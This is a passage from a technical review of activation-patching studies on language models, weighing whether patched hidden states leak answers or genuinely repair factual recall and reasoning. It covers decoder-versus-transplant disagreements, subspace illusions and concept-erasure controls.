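A fair comparison would score random vectors just as generously. In a sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 patches succeeded, an average of 650 per problem. Of these, 20.7% still worked with random vectors, or about 135 per problem. If those successes were evenly spread, random vectors would also have recovered almost every problem, but they may have been concentrated in the easier ones.

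The model's output after a patch is more informative than the recovery rate. The prompt included an instruction not to show steps, but many patches caused the model to show them anyway.

| Output after the patch | Share of patches, donor in first quarter of reasoning | Share of patches, donor in last quarter | Success rate, all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 21.9% | 9.8% | 62.5% |
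| Equations only | 19.5% | 15.3% | 51.8% |
| Shortened reasoning | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.6% |
| Answer only | 32.9% | 48.6% | 10.8% |

If a patch supplied a finished answer, the model should have been able to output it at once, but its immediate answers were right only 10.8% of the time, hardly more often than without a patch. By these figures, only about one in six successful patches produced an answer without any steps. In most of the others, the model reached the answer by writing out a calculation.

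Other comparisons are evidence against leakage as the main explanation. Patches using states from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for states from the results of calculations, where we would expect an answer to be easiest to find. States from the first quarter of the reasoning, when the model has usually not yet worked out the answer, worked better than those from the last quarter. When the model had enough room to write, the best combination of position and layer in the first quarter recovered up to 80% of problems, close to the 84.6% the model solves with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

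Some leakage probably occurred. Immediate answers were right 15.3% of the time when the donor came from the last quarter of the reasoning, compared with 9.1% for the first quarter. Late in the chain, the state just before the final number has to specify that number for the model to write it. With fewer than 25 tokens to write, the model recovered the most problems from donors in the last quarter, though only after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

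Patching still worked for all but six of the 211 problems where the donor's reasoning ended in a wrong answer. In one problem, five springs each create one jellyfish every second, and the task is to find how many they create in four hours. The donor's written reasoning gave 720,000. Patching in a state from the word "jelly", taken after the first layer, made the direct-answer run write "5 × 60 × 60 × 4 = 72,000", which is correct. A state that early can't have contained a result the donor run never reached, so the direct-answer run must have done this calculation itself.

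These patches mostly got the model to resume writing out its reasoning. When a patch repairs factual recall, the model has to produce the answer as its next word. Here, it had dozens or hundreds of tokens to compute the answer and could read each intermediate result back from its own text. A patch that conveyed only an instruction to show the steps could therefore explain much of the improvement.

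We can't tell whether the states carried more than that, such as a plan for the particular problem, because every donor came from the same question as its recipient. *Why Can't They Remember?*, a study of how models remember sounds, has the same limitation because each donor has the same correct class as its recipient.

### Directions built from successful patches

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends this work to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and questions about films. Its researchers again patched states from written reasoning into direct-answer prompts, now only at late layers. They sorted the states from each question into those that led to the right answer and those that did not. If $c_q^+$ and $c_q^-$ are the averages of the two groups for question $q$, the direction for that question is

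$$d_q \propto c_q^+ - 0.5\,c_q^-$$

They then turned the final-token state of the direct-answer prompt to point along $d_q$, without changing the vector's length. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Step-by-step reasoning reached 69% and 77%. With this change, the models wrote only 19 tokens on average.

However, the procedure uses the correct answer to each question. It selects the states that already produced this answer in this prompt, averages them, and puts the average back in the same place. If the answer is "True", the selected states are the ones that made the model say "True", and they need not have anything else in common. The researchers present the result as a test of what some direction can achieve. When they tried to predict the direction from the direct-answer prompt alone, accuracy did not improve.

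They also averaged the directions over all the questions in a task. This average can't specify a different answer for each question, but it could still carry a general signal, such as one to work through the steps. The table shows Llama's accuracy on some of the tasks.

| Task | No change | Question's own direction | Task's average direction | Average of the question's failed states | Tokens written with own direction |
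|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 9% | 86% | 32% | 6% | 39 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 48% | 1% | 55 |
| True-or-false logic | 58% | 100% | 54% | 7% | 3 |
| Finding the sarcastic statement | 62% | 95% | 72% | 3% | 5 |
| Average of all 25 tasks | 46% | 85% | 46% | 9% | 19 |

For the true-or-false questions, leakage is the simplest explanation. The question's own direction gave perfect accuracy within about three tokens, while the task's average direction gave no improvement. A patch that only disrupted the model should leave about half of its true-or-false answers correct, but patching in the average of the failed states left only 7% correct. Those states apparently carried the wrong answer, although some of the drop may come from outputs with no readable answer, which also counted as wrong. The researchers patched Llama at layer 29 of 32, where a patched final-token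 state usually overwrites the output.

On arithmetic, by contrast, the average direction raised accuracy from 9% to 32% on word problems and from 0% to 48% on multistep problems, so part of the effect is general. This fits the earlier finding that many patches restart written reasoning. The question's own direction raised accuracy much more, so it must also have carried something specific to the problem.

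The direction could carry a plan, an intermediate result or the answer. One problem says that Ali has \$21 and receives half of Leila's \$100. Without intervention, the model answered 121. With the problem's own direction, it wrote that it should add \$21 and \$50, and got \$71. The donor's reasoning had already calculated the \$50, so the direction may have supplied it. But the model could also have halved \$100 itself without writing down the step, because the calculation is easy.

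The researchers trained probes to tell successful states from failed ones. A probe trained on one task did better than chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, in both models. Successful states therefore share something across tasks, and it can't be a particular answer. It could be a signal to compute, or a sign that the model is about to output an answer, which states that leak the answer would also share.

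Applying one question's direction to another question would help decide whether the patches carried the answer. On the true-or-false task, a researcher could take the direction from a question whose answer is "True" and apply it to one whose answer is "False". If the model then answered "True", the direction carried the answer.

### Reasoning states from another question

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, moved activations between questions, using 32 short arithmetic problems and a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They copied the outputs of selected attention heads, instead of whole hidden states, from runs with written reasoning into runs that had to answer directly. They patched the position where the model gives its answer.

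They measured how far the recipient's predictions were from the model's own predictions for the same problem after written reasoning. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.69 for completely different ones. It started at an average of 0.387 and fell to 0.242 with donors from the same problem. Donors from other problems reduced it less, and random activations did not reproduce the improvement.

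The effect of donors from other problems is hard to attribute to leaked answers, since different problems usually have different answers. This effect suggests that part of what the heads carry is reusable across problems. Donors from the same problem have a larger effect, which could come from the answer, the numbers in the problem or the steps of its solution.

This is weak evidence about corrections, though. The target was the model's prediction after written reasoning, which was wrong for about a third of the problems, so a patch could score well by moving the recipient toward an error. The score also covers only the first token of the answer. Different answers can start with the same token, and a patch could improve the score just by making numbers more likely than words. Dura and colleagues did not report how often the donor's own answer appeared.

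### Errors in languages other than English

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) corrected factual errors with vectors averaged over many prompts. They asked Llama-3.2-3B about ten kinds of facts, such as a country's main religion, in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered 21.3% of these prompts correctly.

They first applied the logit lens to the final-token states of the failing runs. In 21.7% of the errors, the right answer appeared in English at around layer 21 of 28, but the model never converted it to the right word in the prompt's language. In the other 78.3%, the English answer did not reach the top of the ranking either. This diagnosis uses a decoder on the recipient, whereas the other studies measured only the effects of patches. It suggests that in some of these runs the model had already retrieved the fact and failed only to express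 it.

For these errors, Lu and colleagues built a vector from two kinds of prompt. One kind asked for the fact, and the other gave the answer in English and asked for a translation. With $\bar h_T$ and $\bar h_C$ for the average final-token states of the translation and fact prompts, the vector is

$$\Delta = \bar h_T - \bar h_C$$

They added it to the final-token state at layer 21. Among runs with the right English answer at that stage, the share that ended in the right word rose from 39.6% to 67.7%.

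The vector is the same for every fact and language, so it can't supply Buddhism for Thailand and a different answer for Brazil. It is also the difference between two averages over the same set of answers, so the answers should largely cancel. The answer came from the recipient's own state, and the patch made the later layers translate it. This counts as repair even though the recipient's state already held the answer in another form.

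The errors without an English answer required an intervention at an earlier layer. Lu and colleagues averaged the final-token states from prompts that began with five worked examples, and added twice this average at layer 3. The logit lens then more often ranked a word for the relation, such as "religion", first at about layer 16 and the right English answer first in later layers, which is the same order as in normal recall.

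An averaged vector can still favor common answers. Many countries share a main religion or an official language, so a vector built from such facts might make "Christianity" or "English" likelier everywhere, which would raise accuracy without improving recall. This bias seems unlikely to explain most of the gain, because layer 3 is very early for a final-token state to carry any answer, and the intermediate steps also improved. Comparing the gains for common and rare answers would test this directly. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 points in the language where the model had done worst. These results come from one model with about 3 billion parameters.

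### The studies compared

None of these studies decoded the right answer from the donor's state before patching it, so the decoder column lists what the researchers decoded instead, if anything.

| Study | Donor | Decoder evidence | Transplant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Same fact, other facts, other relations, and a fact-free direction | None | Other facts correct the error almost as often as the same fact | Repair, of an artificial failure |
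| Akarlar | Correct run of the same prompt, after its first generated token | Probe predicts the error rate, not the answer | Other prompts correct few errors; donor answers not counted | Undecided; leakage likely if the first token begins the answer |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | Written reasoning on the same problem | None | No donors from other problems | Mostly restarted reasoning; may also carry part of the solution |
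| *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* | States from the same question that had already produced the right answer | Probe predicts whether a patch succeeds | Task averages help mainly in arithmetic | Probably leakage on true-or-false questions; mixed in arithmetic |
| Dura and colleagues | Attention outputs from the same or another problem | None | Other problems help, but less | Some reusable content; corrections not measured directly |
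| Lu and colleagues, translation vector | Average over facts and languages | Logit lens finds the English answer in the recipient | One vector helps with many different answers | Repair of the final translation |
| Lu and colleagues, recall vector | Average over prompts with worked examples | Logit lens finds the relation, then the answer, more often | One vector helps with many different answers | Probably repair of recall |

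## What follows when decoders and transplants disagree?

A researcher can test whether a patch that turned "Lyon" into "Paris" carried the answer by decoding the donor's state and running cross-subject transplants at the same layer and position. The two tests can disagree because a decoder measures what someone could extract from a state, while a transplant measures what the recipient's remaining layers do with it. The table lists the main explanations for each combination of results when the patch replaces a whole final-token state.

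| Donor's answer decodable? | Transplant yields donor's answer? | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The state carries the answer; or it carries the subject and the request, from which both the decoder and the recipient compute the answer |
| Yes | No | The later layers don't use the decoded content; or the decoder supplied the answer itself; or the recipient's own answer outweighed the donor's |
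| No | Yes | The state carries the answer in a form the decoder misses; or it carries the subject and the request, or a pointer to a place in the prompt, and the recipient finds the answer |
| No | No | The state carries a request, a general condition for recall, or nothing relevant; or neither test was sensitive enough |

If both tests detect the donor's answer, repair is unlikely. If neither does, the recipient-answer rate helps distinguish a repair from a patch that did nothing. The two cases where only one test detects the donor's answer are harder to interpret.

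### Decodable content that the model doesn't use

*Slot Machines* tested Qwen3-32B on 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits. At layer 45 of 64, a probe predicted a character's trait almost perfectly from the hidden states at the periods ending that character's sentences. It also predicted the trait well from the periods in the next character's description, so those states had information about both characters.

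The researchers then used short lists, such as "Alice is funny. Bob is cool.", and asked the model whether anyone was tall. When they copied in the states at Alice's sentence from a prompt where Alice is tall, the model shifted toward "yes". When they copied in the states at Bob's sentence from the same prompt, the answer hardly changed, although those states should also have indicated that the previous character was tall. We can't be certain that the states did indicate this, because the researchers had trained the probe on the long descriptions, not on these lists.

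When the question was who came after Alice, patching the states at Bob's sentence did change the answer. The effect was larger through the attention keys, which determine where later tokens attend, than through the values, which determine what those tokens collect. The model apparently uses the trace of Alice to locate Bob but not to answer questions about Alice, so a model may use the same decodable content for one question and not for another.

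Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, compared decoding with patching one direction at a time. They gave Qwen3-8B a history of file operations and asked whether a certain file was locked. The prompts came in pairs that differed in one token, the file's initial lock value. At the last token of the question, they replaced either the whole state or only its component along one direction. They measured how much of the difference between the two prompts' answers each patch reproduced.

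In late layers, a logistic probe separated locked files from unlocked ones with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But patching along the probe's direction reproduced at most 2% of the difference. Patching along the mean-difference direction, the average difference between the states of paired prompts, reproduced about as much as patching the whole state. Random directions reproduced nothing, although they sometimes decoded the lock well above chance. Above-chance decoding from a single direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction matters.

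A small example shows how the best direction for decoding can have almost no effect. Let $x$ be 1 for a locked file and −1 for an unlocked one, and let the state be

$$h = (x + 10u,\; u)$$

where $u$ is a small quantity unrelated to the lock. Subtracting ten times the second coordinate from the first gives exactly $x$, so the best probe uses the direction $(1, -10)$. Suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate. Two prompts with the same $u$ but different locks have states that differ by $(2, 0)$, and the component of this difference along the probe's direction is

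$$\frac{(2,0)\cdot(1,-10)}{1^2+10^2}\,(1,-10) = \frac{2}{101}\,(1,-10)$$

Patching along the probe's direction changes the first coordinate by $2/101$, about 1% of the full difference of 2. The mean difference lies along $(1, 0)$, so patching along it transfers the full difference. The probe's direction decodes well because it cancels the noise, but the model in this example doesn't cancel it.

Mouseli and Moayedi also found that the directions depended on what the model had to output. Directions estimated from the question about the lock reproduced at most 2% of the effect on the model's next command, which should also depend on the lock. Their experiments used a value stated in the prompt, so they don't show how often this happens with facts recalled from the weights.

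A transplant may also fail because the recipient's prompt is too explicit. Quirke inserted a direction already known to make Qwen perform a comparison task. The direction raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite task. The same could happen with a prompt that asks for a capital. A patch that should work, such as one from a layer near the top of the model, is a useful check. If even that patch doesn't produce the donor's answer, the code is probably at fault.

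### Effects without a decodable answer

When a transplant produces the donor's answer but the decoder doesn't find that answer in the hidden state, the state may carry the subject's identity instead. A decoder that writes out the subject's name can detect this.

A state can also point to an answer elsewhere in the prompt. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information to the final token about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this information to attend to the other name and copy it.

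Makelov and colleagues copied the final-token state after layer 8 between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. The right answer is "Mary" in both prompts, so a state that carried the name itself would have left the output unchanged. Instead, the patch made the model prefer "John" in 54.8% of cases, and patching along a single learned direction did so in 74.8%. The copied state specified a name's position, and that position held the wrong name in the recipient prompt.

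A pointer can produce the donor's answer only if that answer is in the recipient's text. It can't make a model answer "Tokyo" to a prompt that mentions only France. Pointers are more plausible when the prompt includes a passage, a list of options or a falsehood that the model could copy.

Finally, the state may contain the answer in a form that no linear decoder can extract. Suppose the states $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both stand for Paris, while $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ stand for Tokyo. No straight line separates the two capitals, so a linear probe must get at least one state wrong, but an MLP can classify all four. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) includes nonlinear codes among the possibilities that a failed linear test leaves open, but doesn't demonstrate one. Nadaf's neural network recovered first letters that both lenses missed, but this doesn't demonstrate a nonlinear code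 either, because a linear probe might have recovered them too.

### How patching one direction can mislead

Patching a single direction seems like a good way to resolve these disagreements, since it tests one part of a state separately from the rest. But Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce the donor's answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patch is

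$$h' = h_{\text{recipient}} + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v\cdot h_{\text{recipient}}\big)\,v$$

The illusion arises as follows:

1. The patch can affect the output only if the donor and the recipient differ along $v$, and if a change along $v$ can alter what the model predicts.
2. Two unrelated directions can each meet one of these conditions. A *disconnected* direction differs between the prompts, but no later component uses it. A *dormant* direction has the same value in both prompts, but would change the output if its value changed.
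3. Let $v$ point halfway between the two. The donor and the recipient now differ along $v$, but only because of the disconnected direction.
4. The patch adds a multiple of $v$, which includes the dormant direction. The dormant direction takes a value it never has in normal runs, and the output changes.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into the three values $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it returns $x$. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is zero for every input, and the third carries $x$ to the output.

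Suppose the recipient's input is 1, with hidden state $(1, 0, 1)$, and the donor's is 5, with hidden state $(5, 0, 5)$. The output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the recipient's state, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the donor's output, even though the third coordinate, which normally determines the output, is still the recipient's. A larger patch that replaces both of the first two coordinates gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1 because the normally dormant second coordinate is set to zero.

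Real models have many disconnected directions inside their MLPs. An MLP expands the state into a longer vector of activations, then compresses it with a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, most affected the choice between the two names. They searched once inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the final-token state after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

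| What the patch replaced | Inside the MLP | Final-token state |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the learned direction inside the MLP had a large effect, but replacing all the activations there slightly helped the model. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. In the final-token state, all the patches except the last had similar effects, as we would expect if the model normally uses that direction. The split for the final-token state is approximate because it treats anything that three of the name-copying heads don't use as disconnected.

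They found the same pattern with facts. Patching a single direction in the MLP activations, with a prompt about the Colosseum as the donor, could change a model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation barely affected the preference between the two cities. So the one-dimensional patch's success was not evidence that this MLP normally supplies the tower's location.

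Meng and colleagues' ROME method changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely reproduce these edits by changing the activations along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the change had almost no effect. A weight edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

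Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their data also fit another explanation, in which the MLP does carry the information, in two parts that normally cancel. Patching one direction would disturb one part and expose the other, whereas replacing the whole activation would preserve the balance. They have no definition of a true explanation that would rule this out. But after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction of this kind with an even stronger effect, which suggests that such directions exist regardless of what the MLP has learned. I find this convincing for the cases they studied.

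Patching a whole hidden state avoids this problem, because it gives every direction a value that occurred in a real run. If a one-dimensional patch yields the donor's answer but the whole-state patch at the same place doesn't, we should suspect the illusion. Jang and colleagues' fact-free direction passes this check, because patching whole states also restored the answers.

### Donors that share only one thing

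We can often learn more by changing the donor than by using another decoder. Suppose a final-token patch from another prompt about the capital of France corrects "Lyon" to "Paris". The donor shares the recipient's subject, request and answer, so any of these could explain the correction.

A same-answer donor is a different prompt with the same answer, such as "The host city of the 2024 Summer Olympics was". It supplies "Paris" without asking for a capital or naming France. A prompt about the capital of Japan supplies the request for a capital but not the answer. If only the Olympics prompt corrects the error, the patch probably leaked the answer. If only the Japan prompt does, the request probably made the difference. If both do, we need to test random vectors and unrelated prompts to find out whether almost any patch would have worked.

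Quirke tested whether attention heads carry a computation by using donors with the same answer but a different computation. In Qwen, part of one head's output contained decodable information about how to select an item from an ordered set. Injecting it raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.222, but the same-answer donors had a comparable effect. The top answer didn't change, even where the choice was close. Quirke took this as evidence that the injection didn't transfer the computation. In a study of leakage, the same result would be evidence that the answer leaked, provided that donors with other answers had less effect.

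Another control keeps the donor's prompt the same except for the content at issue. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert endorsed a wrong option. The endorsement made models much more likely to choose that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. To test whether the explanation still depended on the endorsement, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it.

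Almost all of the patch's effect was unrelated to which option the expert in the donor prompt endorsed. The patch moved the model's predictions by 0.194, and by 0.189 when the expert endorsed a different wrong option. In a version that replaced the expert's sentence with a neutral one of the same length, the difference between the two donors was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Matching the length mattered because deleting the sentence, as an earlier version did, shifted all the later positions and produced a spurious effect.

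A donor that differs in only one respect can also be misleading if that is the only donor we try. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The inputs are a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

With $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. Linear probes decoded the quotient $N/B^D$ from the token for $D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. This result is consistent with the model computing the quotient there and sending it to the output.

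Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions receive from that token with what they receive in a donor run. When the donor had a different digit position $D$, the models gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. When the donor had a different number $N$ or base $B$, the models always kept the recipient's answer, although the quotient had usually changed. The token therefore supplied only the digit position, which the models combined with the recipient's number and base. The quotient was also substantially decodable before training, another reason not to infer from the probe that the models use it.

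If Darade and Thorat had varied only $D$, they would have found a decodable quotient and a donor-answer rate near 100%, and both would have supported the wrong conclusion. When the answer is a fact, Agarwal's wrong-entity control guards against the same mistake by using a donor about another country.

### Deleting the decoded answer

If a decoder finds the answer and a transplant produces it, the recipient may still have relied on something else in the state. A removal test checks this by deleting the decoded answer before the patch:

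1. Find a direction $u$, of length 1, that distinguishes the donor's answer from other answers, using a lens, a probe or a difference of means.
2. In the donor's state $h$, set the component along $u$ to its average $u\cdot\bar h$ over many donors.
3. Patch the edited state into the recipient and record the donor-answer rate.
4. Repeat this with random directions $r$ of length 1, moving the state by the same distance.

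The edited state and its control are

$$h_{\text{deleted}} = h - \big(u\cdot(h-\bar h)\big)\,u, \qquad h_{\text{control}} = h - \big(u\cdot(h-\bar h)\big)\,r$$

Using the average instead of zero keeps the state closer to those the model normally produces. The control uses the distance measured along $u$, because deleting a random direction in the ordinary way would usually move the state by a different amount.

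Suppose that 120 of 200 transplants yield the donor's answer, and that these invented results follow:

| Edit to the donor's state | Donor's answer | Donor-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.60 |
| Answer direction deleted | 18 | 0.09 |
| Random direction, same distance | 114 | 0.57 |

Most of the effect then depended on the answer direction. If the deletion had left 112 donor answers, the recipient would probably have obtained the answer from another part of the state. We could run the same test on donors about the recipient's subject and count how many corrections remain.

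Random directions are too weak a control. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh decoded, with an $R^2$ of about 0.95, which option the expert had endorsed, then deleted the decoded direction. Deleting it moved the explanation's next-word prediction only 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice did, but reliably more than deleting random directions with the same statistics as the model's states. However, deleting directions fitted in the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. So most of the effect came from the fitting procedure or from general features of the states, and the comparison with random directions would not have shown this.

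How far an edit moves the hidden state also matters. In Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh replaced the decoded component with its value from a prompt where the expert endorsed another option. This was the only test in which the decoded direction clearly outperformed both controls. But this edit moved the state about three times as far as the same edit along the shuffled-label direction and twelve times as far as along the random one, so the larger effect may reflect the larger edit.

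Researchers call this kind of deletion concept erasure. Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021. In this method, researchers remove a property from a model's states and check whether the model's predictions change. As Eftekharizadeh notes, the method already compares the learned directions with an equal number of random ones, and restores the property to check that its removal caused the change. A later method, LEACE, uses a formula to change the states as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from predicting the property better than it could without them.

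Incomplete erasure can hide the fact that a patch is leaking. In the locked-file example, deleting the probe's direction $(1, -10)$ would leave about 99% of the lock's contribution to the first coordinate, the only one the later layers use. The output would hardly change even though the model depends on the lock. Training a new probe on the edited states would show that the lock is still decodable.

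LEACE would solve the problem in that example, but not in the one where the answer depends on a combination of two coordinates. If the four states are equally common, the average state is the same for Paris and Tokyo, so LEACE would find no linear information to remove and would leave the states unchanged. An MLP could still compute the answer from them.

Even after the donor's answer, Tokyo, is completely erased from the patched state, the recipient may still output it, because the recipient can retrieve Tokyo again if the state still encodes Japan and the request for a capital.

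Deleting too much causes the opposite error. The direction for Paris may overlap with those for France, French and cities in general. Removing it could also damage the request, and a correction that depended only on the request would then disappear. To test for this damage, we can patch the edited state into a prompt about Spain at a layer where the unedited state makes the model answer "Madrid". If the edited state does not, the deletion has probably removed part of the request.

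The subspace illusion can also affect deletions. In the tiny network, deleting the misleading direction from $(5, 0, 5)$ by setting its component to zero gives $(2.5, -2.5, 5)$, and the output falls from 5 to 0. It looks as if we deleted the input, but the third value, which the network normally uses, is still 5. The output falls because the deletion changed the dormant value from 0 to -2.5. A large drop after deleting a learned direction is therefore not enough to show that the model was using it. It is better to delete directions from the hidden state after a layer than from the activations inside an MLP, and to check that the effect persists after removing any part of the direction that later layers ignore.
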